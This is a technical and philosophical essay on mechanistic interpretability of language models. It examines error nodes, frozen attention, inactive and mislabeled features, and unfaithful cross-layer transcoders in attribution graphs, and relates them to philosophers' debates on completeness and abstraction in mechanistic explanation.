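Even if a correction marks researchers' ignorance of which feature is wrong, that is ignorance about the transcoder, and learning more about the model's mechanism might reveal no further part. Craver distinguishes how complete a description is from how accurate it is. The missing +1 makes the graph less complete, while the false +3 makes it less accurate. A filler term shows where a description is incomplete, but an error node combines both effects in one vector, and filling in details would remedy only the incompleteness.

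The size of the error can't distinguish these cases. The error would also be −2 if all the features were accurate and the transcoder had missed a real inhibitory contribution of −2 from the layer. The node would then be a filler term for that contribution. The second premise should therefore require that something in the network makes the contribution, and the conclusion holds only for the part of the error that meets this condition. For many error nodes, nobody knows how large that part is.

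### What to do about the gap

"Filler term" is one of at least four classifications open to a researcher, and each implies different work.

| Classification | What it implies about the model | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | A component turns known inputs into known outputs in an unknown way | Find its inputs, then open it |
| Filler term | Something real contributes here and lacks a description | Find the part and describe it |
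| Measurement residual | Nothing in particular; the fit is imperfect | Improve the fit and report how large the misfit is |
| Correction term | Nothing; the features contain a mistake | Find and remove the mistake |

A black box must have described inputs, and an error node in a transcoder graph has none. The whole MLP layer fits the definition better because researchers can record exactly what goes in and what comes out. Someone who treats the error as a black box should first restore its connections to earlier layers, for example with gradients. Knowing that an error depends mostly on one earlier word, for instance, would narrow down what it might contain.

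If the error is a filler term, a larger dictionary, or one trained on text like the prompt, may replace it with named features. Researchers can also train a second dictionary on the errors, as Engels and colleagues did for autoencoders. A new feature should pass something like Rabiza's recomposition test on a small scale. If it describes a real part, adding it should improve the replacement model's answers on new prompts and its predictions about interventions, not just shrink one error.

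Calling an error node a "measurement residual" is misleading in one respect. Instrument noise averages out over repeated readings, but running the same prompt again gives the same error, because the network is deterministic and researchers read its activations exactly. The error comes from the form of the approximation. The label still suits errors made up of many small discrepancies, none of which matters by itself. Listing them all would teach little, so it makes more sense to fit a better transcoder or to state how much the misfit could change the conclusion.

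If an error node is a correction term, researchers can investigate the transcoder by recomputing the feature activations with a better encoder, changing the penalty, or checking whether the suspect feature is active where its label predicts. Each active feature writes in the direction given by its decoder vector, so a correction for one false feature should point in exactly the opposite direction. An active feature is therefore suspect if the error points strongly against it. This test is only partial, because decoder directions overlap and a real inhibitory contribution could also point against the feature.

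Training several transcoders on the same layer would help to separate the cases. In the example, some of the other transcoders would probably have a feature for the missing contribution of 1, and the false 3 would often disappear if it was an accident of one training run. Agreement among the transcoders would be some evidence, but not conclusive, because they are all built on the assumption that the layer's output is a sparse sum of directions and could make the same mistake or miss the same part.

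## Gaps that the completeness score does not count

An error node marks a place where the transcoder failed to reproduce an MLP's output. Attribution graphs have other gaps that no node marks. They do not explain why attention moved information between positions, and they show only the features that were active. The labels on those features can be vague or wrong. A transcoder can also reproduce every MLP output exactly but compute it differently from the model. The replacement and completeness scores do not reflect these gaps, because they count only the influence of error nodes and pruned nodes.

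### Frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued it with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for the word "Sally" lead directly to features that promote "Sally" as the next word, and to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not how it found the name to copy.

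An attention sublayer consists of several heads, each with its own pattern of weights. Some, called induction heads, attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. At the second "Aunt", such a head attends to "Sally" because "Sally" followed the first "Aunt". Earlier methods could trace this mechanism in two-layer models that contain only attention, so Ameisen and colleagues describe its absence from their graph as a kind of regression.

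The scores miss the gap because the method freezes the attention patterns, so information that attention carries counts as ordinary influence from a token or a feature. A model with only attention layers would have no MLPs to reconstruct, so its graph would have no error nodes. Every path back from the output would end at a token, and both scores would be 1, but the graph would not show why the model attended to those tokens.

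The gap matters more when finding the right position is the hard part of the task. In another example, the prompt asked what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", but did not show how Haiku chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that the answer depended on them. They guessed that attention heads search for these features, but could not test this with their graphs. They write that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

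### Tracing where attention goes

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of both explanations. Their method uses the fact that a head computes a score for each pair of positions, the query position $q$ that receives information and the key position $k$ that it might come from. Leaving out normalisation, the score is

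$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. A sparse autoencoder lets us write each stream as a sum of features, a constant $b$ and an error $e$, so that $x = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e$. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\,a_j^{k}\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e.$$

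Each term in the sum shows how much one feature at the query position and one at the key position jointly raise or lower the attention score.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered two steps. First, heads at the first "Sally" matched a "first name" feature there with a title feature on "Aunt" and carried the title's information forward, so the "Sally" token then had features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Second, heads at the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

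The results for the multiple-choice prompt supported the earlier guess. The important attention heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer.

This extra detail is hard to add because the number of routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by putting a residual-stream autoencoder at every layer, but edges through the MLPs are then no longer exactly linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. They also tried learned replacements for the attention layers and autoencoders on the attention outputs, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Standard attribution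 graphs avoid these errors by using the original attention patterns, so they have little error partly because they leave attention unexplained.

Errors also enter each attention score from both the query and key positions. If error supplied a tenth of the relevant signal at each position, the error-free terms would make up only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score. The method explains scores, but a head's attention weight on a position depends on how that position's score compares with all the others. Finding out why a head did not attend elsewhere still requires inspecting the graph by hand.

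Other researchers have tried to make attention easier to interpret. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the query-key space into a few interpretable components and found that a head's attention score is high when query and key features align within them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the attention and the MLPs of a two-layer transformer with sparse parts. It recovered the induction circuit but little else, which the paper attributes to the small model's limited abilities. Multitoken transcoders, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, imitate attention with features that each use a weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns. Those patterns still come from the original model, so this replacement alone would not explain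 them.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights became zero. Accounting for 90% of the attention behind each edge of a graph took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. This makes attention much easier to trace, but the explanation describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

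Labels for heads also need care. According to a later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a head can behave quite differently on broad data than on the dataset used to study it. For example, a head that matches aunts with names on one prompt may do many other things elsewhere.

### Features that stay off

Attribution graphs show only active features, but a feature can matter because something switched it off. Ameisen and colleagues report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and familiar questions suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model makes up an answer about someone it knows nothing about requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were off.

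Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of zero and receives +6 from features that are active on most questions and −9 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Its total input is −3, so it stays off. The −9 determines whether the model answers, but the graph omits the "can't answer" feature and every edge into it. This omission doesn't change the scores, because a feature with zero activation has no influence on the output.

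Researchers who already suspect that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and keeping the features that were active for at least one name in each pair. This method requires knowing what to compare, but one attraction of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis. Researchers could instead switch off the active features one at a time and note which inactive ones turn on.

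The problem remains even with weights measured across many prompts. A dictionary has so many features that most pairs have some weight between them, and many of these weights never affect anything. Researchers filter these out by keeping pairs that are often active together, but this tends to discard suppressive pairs, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

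### Labels and groups as filler terms

The scores depend only on the numbers in the graph, so replacing every feature's label with a random word would not change them. But a feature may not represent what people think it represents, and Ameisen and colleagues call this gap a major source of error.

Their arithmetic experiments show how easy it is to get a label wrong. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Some are "lookup" features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers first labelled this feature "sum ends in 5" because a 5 tended to come next in the passages where it was most active. They could correct the label only because two-digit addition has just 10,000 possible problems, which let them plot when the feature was active on every one.

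The wrong label would also have hidden a step of the computation. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a single feature read the two numbers directly and detected every sum equal to 5. Let $p(x)$ be what it receives from the first number and $r(y)$ what it receives from the second. It would have to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, but

$$\big[p(1)+r(4)\big]+\big[p(2)+r(3)\big] = \big[p(1)+r(3)\big]+\big[p(2)+r(4)\big].$$

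If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network of this kind therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the numbers and representing their sum, and the lookup features provide it. Someone who mistook them for sum features would not see why that step is needed.

This is close to Craver's worry about filler terms. An error node is plainly unexplained, but a label such as "say X", which Ameisen and colleagues give to features that promote a particular word, looks like an explanation of what a part does. They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve of the prompts they had written for Haiku to complete with "during", but each "say during" feature was active on only some of them. Features also tended to be less general in larger transcoders. The label names the effect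 that these features share but not the conditions under which each one is active. Nobody has described those conditions, and "encode" leaves out the same kind of detail.

The groups in published diagrams can hide even more. Ameisen and colleagues combine features by hand into "supernodes". One contains three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, which is sensible for explaining an acronym because only the initial D matters. But their group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They did not measure how coherent the groups are and left readers to judge.

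A defender of labels can reply that they yield predictions, which the word "encode" seldom does. If a feature represents a number ending in 6, suppressing it should change the last digit of the sum. When the researchers suppressed these features in 36 + 59, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Researchers can also test a label for planning strictly. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a study of rhyming by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen required evidence that a model's features predict a word before the model writes it and causally affect that word.

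A wrong label can still pass intervention tests. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 promotes answers ending in 5, so suppressing it and checking the output would have seemed to confirm the label "sum ends in 5". The mistake appears only on problems such as 7 + 8, where a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active but the lookup feature is not. Interventions can also give unexpected results. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

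Outside arithmetic, nobody can list all the relevant inputs, and different kinds of evidence about a feature can conflict. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should complete with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. The feature that contributed most to the output "18" looked like a detector for later dates, judging by the passages that activated it most. On the task itself, however, it mostly promoted numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

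Another feature had the opposite problem. It was active before small numbers in many kinds of text, but on the task it affected the output only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire suggests that the output measurements miss interactions because they treat each feature in isolation, but leaves the cause open. Calling both features "greater-than" would make the graph easier to read but hide the mismatch between when they are active and how they affect the output.

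### Low error with the wrong mechanism

Correct labels would not help if the features computed the answer differently from the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a circuit must match the model's outputs to match its algorithm, but that no unified framework exists for measuring how well the algorithms match.

In an extreme case, transcoders can get perfect scores by memorising the answers. Suppose a transcoder has one feature for each of a finite set of MLP inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, all different and of equal length. Feature $i$ has encoder vector $x_i$, a threshold just below $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$, and decoder vector $\mathrm{MLP}(x_i)/\lVert x_i\rVert^2$. On input $x_i$, only feature $i$ is active, because $x_i$ has a larger dot product with itself than with any other vector of the same length. The reconstruction is therefore exact. If every layer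 has a transcoder like this, there are no errors on these inputs and both scores are 1, with one feature active at each position. But an input that differs enough from all the stored ones activates no features.

Training on billions of tokens makes anything so crude unlikely, but milder versions are possible. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread constructs toy examples in which a transcoder's mechanism differs from the model's. It also argues that the two can differ only so much, because a transcoder has to match the model's true internal state after each layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

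Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint, since a feature at an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests the consequences on a tiny network whose mechanism the researchers set by hand. It computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)" from four inputs that are each +1 or −1, where XOR means that exactly one of the two is +1. The first layer has four neurons:

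$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$.

The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it never activated a second-layer feature. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the result straight into the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders learned the real second step. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the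 network, which confirms that this step matters.

A single feature could replace both steps. The formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ gives 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three more formulas with different signs cover the remaining true cases. An attribution graph built from such features would have no error nodes and perfect scores, but it would be missing the AND step.

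This shortcut reduces the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $n$ layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{n}$, whereas $n$ separate features of length 1 have a total length of $n$. With four layers, the lengths are 2 and 4, before the tanh in the penalty shrinks the difference between large values. Shortcuts also raise the replacement score by shortening the paths.

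One commenter on an early write-up argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. For $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original network gives $i=1$, but all four shortcut formulas give 0. The researchers thought faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two procedures for multiplication can agree on every input and still work differently.

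Another commenter asked why it matters that the transcoder uses one step when one layer is enough to compute the function. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task. The commenter also suspected that the researchers' example from a real language model was just a case of one missing feature.

That example came from Gemma 2 2B, which completes the MIT software licence's "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". A graph from per-layer transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with features for words related to selling. Weakening the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no such verb features and made it look as if the model had simply memorised the text. Nobody knows which account is right, and the researchers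 concede that the per-layer transcoders might have produced intermediate structure that the model does not have.

Other evidence is broader but indirect. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. The researchers suggested penalising each decoder vector separately, but a commenter who had tried something similar on the Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The penalty's geometry may therefore be only part of the cause.

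Ameisen and colleagues noticed this risk. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two sets of features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the shorter cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

### Tests of the mechanism

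Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly than any score does, by making the same changes to the local replacement model and the original and comparing their responses. They altered features and also added either the directions that features read or random directions. One layer later, the responses had a similarity of 0.8 and an error of 0.4. Even with the best possible scaling, a response with that similarity has an error of $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so most of the early discrepancy is in the direction of the response rather than its size.

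Over later layers, the directions drifted apart gradually, while the sizes could diverge catastrophically. The researchers suspect the cause is the normalisation denominators, which the local replacement model does not recompute after a change. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors on ordinary text but responded to interventions less faithfully, with slightly worse directions and considerably worse sizes.

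Predictions for pairs of features did better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and the effect of switching off the earlier feature. But the researchers compared influence with the absolute size of each effect, so this correlation doesn't show whether a feature that excites another in the graph also excites it in the model. The case studies test even less, because researchers usually alter whole groups of features, often by a negative multiple of their original values, and report the layer range with the strongest effect.

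*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* identifies one reason why predictions about interventions fail. It studies autoencoders that keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores at each position, a rule called TopK. Suppose that $k=2$ and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.2. The standard graph predicts that the second feature falls to 2.8, but the third feature now scores higher, so the second drops to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. This small intervention changed which features are active, and the graph has no node for the one that turned on.

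On five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's set of active features in 74% to 89% of cases. The study's proposed "margin graph" adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top $k$ again. On one pair, this reduced the median error in predicted activation changes from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

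On subject–verb agreement, the margin graph predicted features better than the standard graph but predicted behaviour worse. The study put each graph's predicted features into the model, kept the old reconstruction error, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form. The average prediction error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard one, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction moves further than the model's activation does. In the real model, the reconstruction error shifts to cancel most of the excess, but the test held that error fixed. The standard graph does better on this test partly because it ignores both the replacement and the cancellation.

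Much of the problem comes from the TopK rule. For a pair of autoencoders with ordinary ReLU, whose features fade gradually to zero, the standard graph's median error was only 0.075, and the margin graph reduced it to 0.022. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU. A JumpReLU feature also jumps between zero and its threshold, but it doesn't compete with other features to be active. The study didn't measure any JumpReLU autoencoders, so the size of the effect in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs is unknown.

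## Completeness against abstraction

In principle, adding every active feature, inactive competitor and attention score to an attribution graph would close many of its gaps, but nobody could read the result. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such an explanation would still be better than a diagram with ten nodes. Their dispute bears on error nodes because, if every added detail improves an explanation, every omission is a fault, even one that makes the explanation usable.

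### The charge against mechanists

*From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts* (Kohar, 2018) quotes Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's complaint that the position of the philosophers of mechanisms "mistakenly implies that more accurate detail concerning mechanisms is always better". The charge has some basis, because Craver's scale runs from sketches to ideally complete descriptions, and readers can easily take an ideally complete description to be one that leaves nothing out.

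Abstraction can improve an explanation by leaving out accurate detail. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* discusses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A square peg with one-inch sides does not fit through a round hole one inch across. The peg's shape explains this, since its diagonal is about 1.41 inches. A list of the position of every molecule in the peg and the hole would contain far more detail, all of it accurate, but it would not show that any other rigid peg of that shape and size would also fail to fit.

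Arnon Levy made a related complaint about Craver's treatment of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations as a phenomenal model. Levy thought the mechanists had no category for deliberately sketchy models, so they could not credit Hodgkin and Huxley for what they achieved by ignoring structure.

Mechanists reject the charge that they think more detail is always better. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Craver's 2007 standard, which requires "all and only" the components, activities and organisational features relevant to the phenomenon, and so excludes irrelevant detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* adds that Craver, in correspondence, denied any commitment to "the more details the better". He noted that he had called ideally complete explanations unwieldy and accepted that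 scientists omit details for good practical reasons. The notes leave open what to make of an ideal of completeness that perhaps nobody should ever reach.

### Relevance to a contrast

Craver and David Kaplan gave a fuller answer in a paper published online in 2018 and in print in 2020. They hold that mechanists want more relevant details, and that relevance depends on how one states the phenomenon. On their view, the phenomenon to be explained is always a contrast between what happened, P, and some alternative, P′. A factor is relevant if changing it can turn P into P′.

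As Kohar reports their definitions, the Salmon-complete mechanism for P versus P′, named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is the set of all and only the factors that are constitutively relevant to that contrast. Call this set $S$, and let $D_M$ be the details that a model $M$ includes. One way to write their norm is

$$D_{M^*}\cap S \;\subsetneq\; D_M\cap S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M \text{ has more explanatory force than } M^* \text{ for P versus P}',$$

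other things being equal. Details outside $S$ earn nothing. For the peg that stuck rather than passing through, the shape and size belong to $S$, whereas a slight shift in one molecule does not, because it would not free the peg. The molecular list therefore has no advantage over the description of the shape. Someone may still leave out a relevant factor to keep a model simple, but on this account the model then becomes more convenient and less explanatory.

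The set $S$ is only as clear as the notion of constitutive relevance. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich call a factor constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it is part of the mechanism responsible for that phenomenon. If the mechanism is in turn defined as the set of relevant factors, the definitions are circular, so experiments have to identify the factors. Craver relies on his pair of experiments, one on the part and one on the whole. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this test remains controversial, and some critics consider it incoherent.

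Kohar accepts that only relevant details count but objects to building contrasts into the phenomenon. If a car is travelling at 90 km/h, one can ask why it isn't travelling at 88, why it isn't travelling at 80, and why it isn't standing still. On Craver and Kaplan's view these are three phenomena with three mechanisms, and two of the mechanisms probably consist of the same parts. The possible contrasts are endless, so one moving car would contain an unlimited number of mechanisms. This is awkward for Craver, who regards mechanisms as real things that exist whether or not anyone discovers them. Scientists also use one model to answer many questions instead of building a new model for each contrast.

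Kohar resolves this by separating mechanisms, mechanism descriptions, and explanatory texts. A mechanism is the real object or process, and each phenomenon has one. A mechanism description is an account of how the mechanism works, and norms of completeness apply to it. An explanatory text answers a particular question, which Kohar writes as a pair $\langle f, G\rangle$, where $f$ is what happened and $G$ is a class of alternatives. The text names some components of the actual mechanism and the replacements that would have produced a member of $G$ instead. It needs to include only what bears on the question, and one can write it from an incomplete description.

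This division fits attribution graphs well. The pruned graph is a mechanism description, and the small diagram that researchers draw from it by hand is an explanatory text. A low completeness score counts against the description but doesn't settle whether the diagram answers the question asked. On Kohar's account, Ameisen and colleagues can therefore reasonably leave their hand-drawn diagrams unscored, provided that they state the question.

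### Abstraction within mechanistic explanation

Other philosophers sympathetic to mechanistic explanation argue, without relying on contrasts, that abstraction is part of it. Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that mechanists had put too much weight on the specifics of the parts. Sometimes the pattern of connections produces the behaviour. A thermostat and a hormone that suppresses its own release both hold a quantity steady because each has a loop in which a rise causes a later fall. An explanation of the steadiness can describe the loop and omit the metal strip or the gland.

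Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two routes, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Together, these routes explain why the model can answer 95 although no single feature on either route determines the whole number. Listing all the features on each route would add detail without making that explanation clearer.

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini went further in 2016 and argued that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction. The phenomenon being explained is usually general, such as how neurons fire, but individual neurons differ in many ways. An explanation that covers all of them must pick out the components and causal powers they share. On this view, leaving out what is peculiar to one neuron helps to identify the mechanism, as well as making the explanation easier to read.

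Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, gives a different reason for simplifying. A model as complex as the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain, which is known as the Bonini paradox. Miłkowski therefore considers some idealisations indispensable for complex systems, including lumping several factors into one variable, as researchers do when they group features. The paradox takes a pure form in interpretability, where researchers already have a perfect copy of the model in its weights and are trying to understand that same copy.

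Completeness can also be defined without counting details. Tudor Baetu proposed in 2015 that a complete mechanistic explanation is like a recipe with no missing step, so that someone who followed it would get the phenomenon. Such an explanation can be short, since a recipe can say "add butter" without explaining how to churn cream, and molecular biologists can refer to a hydrogen bond without explaining it. By this standard, a local replacement model is a recipe that includes unexplained error corrections, computed for a single prompt. The replacement model without those corrections is a fairer candidate, since it has to work from what the features describe. But it could still produce the right output by the wrong method. The transcoder that memorises every input would pass Baetu's test on those inputs, so passing it does not show that the language model works the same way.

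Michael Strevens's *Depth* (2008) gives a procedure for deciding what an explanation can leave out. It starts with a causal model detailed enough to entail the event, then removes each element or makes it less specific, as long as the model still entails the event. The elements that remain are the ones that made a difference to the event. An explanation of why a balloon filled can omit the exact velocity of each gas molecule, because the balloon would also have filled if the molecules had moved at many other velocities. The procedure needs care when there are backup causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard case, in which Billy's rock shatters a bottle that Suzy's would have shattered a moment later. Even without Billy's throw in the description, the shattering still seems to follow. Similarly, if a feature and an error node in a network would each have been enough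 to produce the output, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, and a careless researcher could discard both.

Strevens also allows black boxes. An explanation can take some background as its framework, described only by what it does, and explain the event given that background. Frozen attention could count as such a framework, and the graph would then explain how the features led to the output, given where the model attended. An error node is harder to accommodate, because a framework of unexplained constants could make almost any explanation look adequate.

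### Two places for detail

*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* argues that omitting detail is not good in itself. Extra detail often improves an explanation, as when "Socrates died because he drank poison" becomes "Socrates died because he drank hemlock". The paper divides an explanation into a basis, which states the particular facts, and a link, a conditional that connects those facts to the event. Both should be as informative as possible. Adding detail makes the basis more informative, but it makes the link less informative because the conditional then applies to fewer cases.

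Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The most informative basis is "Bob coughed", which entails that someone coughed. The most informative link is "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", which entails that Bob's cough would annoy him. Detail therefore belongs in the basis and not in the condition of the link, so that the reader learns both that Bob coughed and that it didn't matter who coughed.

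The paper warns against making a link more general by using a category defined by its effects. "Substances in the cyano group cause death" covers more cases than "cyanide causes death" and so is more informative. "Poisons cause death" is a weaker claim, despite sounding more general, if "poison" simply means something that harms organisms. The category then adds little to a claim about its effects, much as "dormitive virtue" adds little to an explanation of why a sleeping pill works.

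### Which parts, and how far down

Even a norm restricted to relevant details has to assume some division into parts. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not supplied one. She compares four models of how a neuron releases neurotransmitters after receiving them. The textbook model describes channels, ions and membranes. A second describes a vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the signal but has no effect on it. A third divides the cell from end to end into four chunks, each changing the state of the next. The fourth describes every atom. All four have organised parts and produce the right outputs from the right inputs, but only the textbook model seems a good explanation.

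Mechanists would exclude the quarter-neurons because they are not real components, but Franklin-Hall finds that they meet Craver's criteria for a real part. Instruments can detect their properties, and changing one quarter-neuron changes the next. They exist in healthy cells, and the properties that matter for the signal are as stable as the signal itself. They also pass Craver's two-way experiment, since disabling a quarter-neuron affects release and stimulating the neuron affects each quarter. Mechanists could reply that biologists don't recognise quarter-neurons, but that only describes the practice that philosophers set out to explain.

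Suppose a researcher splits each MLP layer's neurons at random into four groups. The researcher can measure each group's output exactly, switch the group off, and see the effect on the next token. Each group's behaviour is as stable as the weights. The groups therefore count as components by the criteria above, and a graph made of them would have no error nodes because together they contain every neuron. Nobody would accept this graph as an explanation, because the groups have no describable role. Transcoders deal with this through the sparsity penalty, which may be a good constraint but does not follow from the norm of completeness.

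The atomic model raises the question of where to stop. Many mechanists think that each behaviour should be explained by the parts one level down, and that how those parts work needs a separate explanation. Franklin-Hall replies that anyone who gains understanding by opening one black box should expect to gain more by opening the boxes inside it, so mechanists must explain what is lost by going further, or at least why nothing more is gained. Kohar and Beate Krickel later made a similar objection to Craver and Kaplan, whose norm settles which parts matter at one level, although details about the parts of those parts may also be relevant. Relevance must end at some level, since the hippocampus plainly matters to spatial memory but the quarks in it do not.

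A graph that stops at features doesn't explain how neurons compute them, but a mechanist who accepts explanation one level at a time can regard features as a sensible stopping point. An error node is a separate problem because it is a gap at the level the graph is meant to describe.

### Omission from knowledge and omission from ignorance

Machamer and colleagues distinguish schemata, which omit details that someone could supply, from sketches, which omit details that nobody can. The dispute over abstraction adds the condition that a good abstraction omits only details that someone knows don't matter to the question.

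An omission therefore raises two separate questions, what the omitted item is and whether it matters:

| | Known not to matter to the question | Known to matter, or nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|
| **Contents known** | A labelled feature with no effect on the answer | A relevant feature cut to keep the diagram short |
| **Contents unknown** | An error that leaves the answer unchanged when removed | An error that may decide the answer |

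Only the lower right cell is a gap in the full sense. An error in the lower left cell is still unexplained, but a researcher can leave it out for the same reason a biologist leaves out the membrane around a nerve cell's nucleus. The author can repair a fault in the upper right cell at any time. Pruned features may belong in either of the upper cells. A low influence score is evidence that a feature doesn't matter, but many small contributions can add up to a large one, and a feature with little influence may still change a close decision.

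The completeness score does not distinguish these cases, because it counts pruned nodes as error. In the small invented graph from earlier, the score is 0.41 after F1 is removed. Of the 170 steps in the random walks, 70 land on the feature still in the graph (41%, described), 58 land on true error nodes (34%, unexplained), and 42 land where F1 used to be (25%, left out on purpose). If F1 had been an error node, the unexplained share would be 59%.

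Reporting the three shares separately would take no extra work, since the software already tracks which nodes it removes. It would also clarify the published scores for the made-up "International Advanced Security Group". The transcoder and the prompt are the same at every pruning threshold, so the drop in completeness comes entirely from pruning. Features that the software never explored for lack of memory would need a fourth share, because researchers could describe them with more computation.

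### Larger dictionaries and narrower features

The usual way to reduce reconstruction error is to train a larger dictionary, but this tends to make the features less abstract. Several specific features often replace one general feature, which researchers call feature splitting. The sparsity penalty can cause splitting even when there is no reconstruction error left to remove.

Suppose that a layer's output on each token is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1. One depends on which of 100 words the model is about to write, and the other on which of 50 kinds of context it is in. If we ignore shrinkage and charge each active feature for the length of the vector it adds, as the penalty on cross-layer transcoders does before its tanh, three dictionaries compare as follows:

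| Dictionary | Features | Active per token | Penalty | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 100 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
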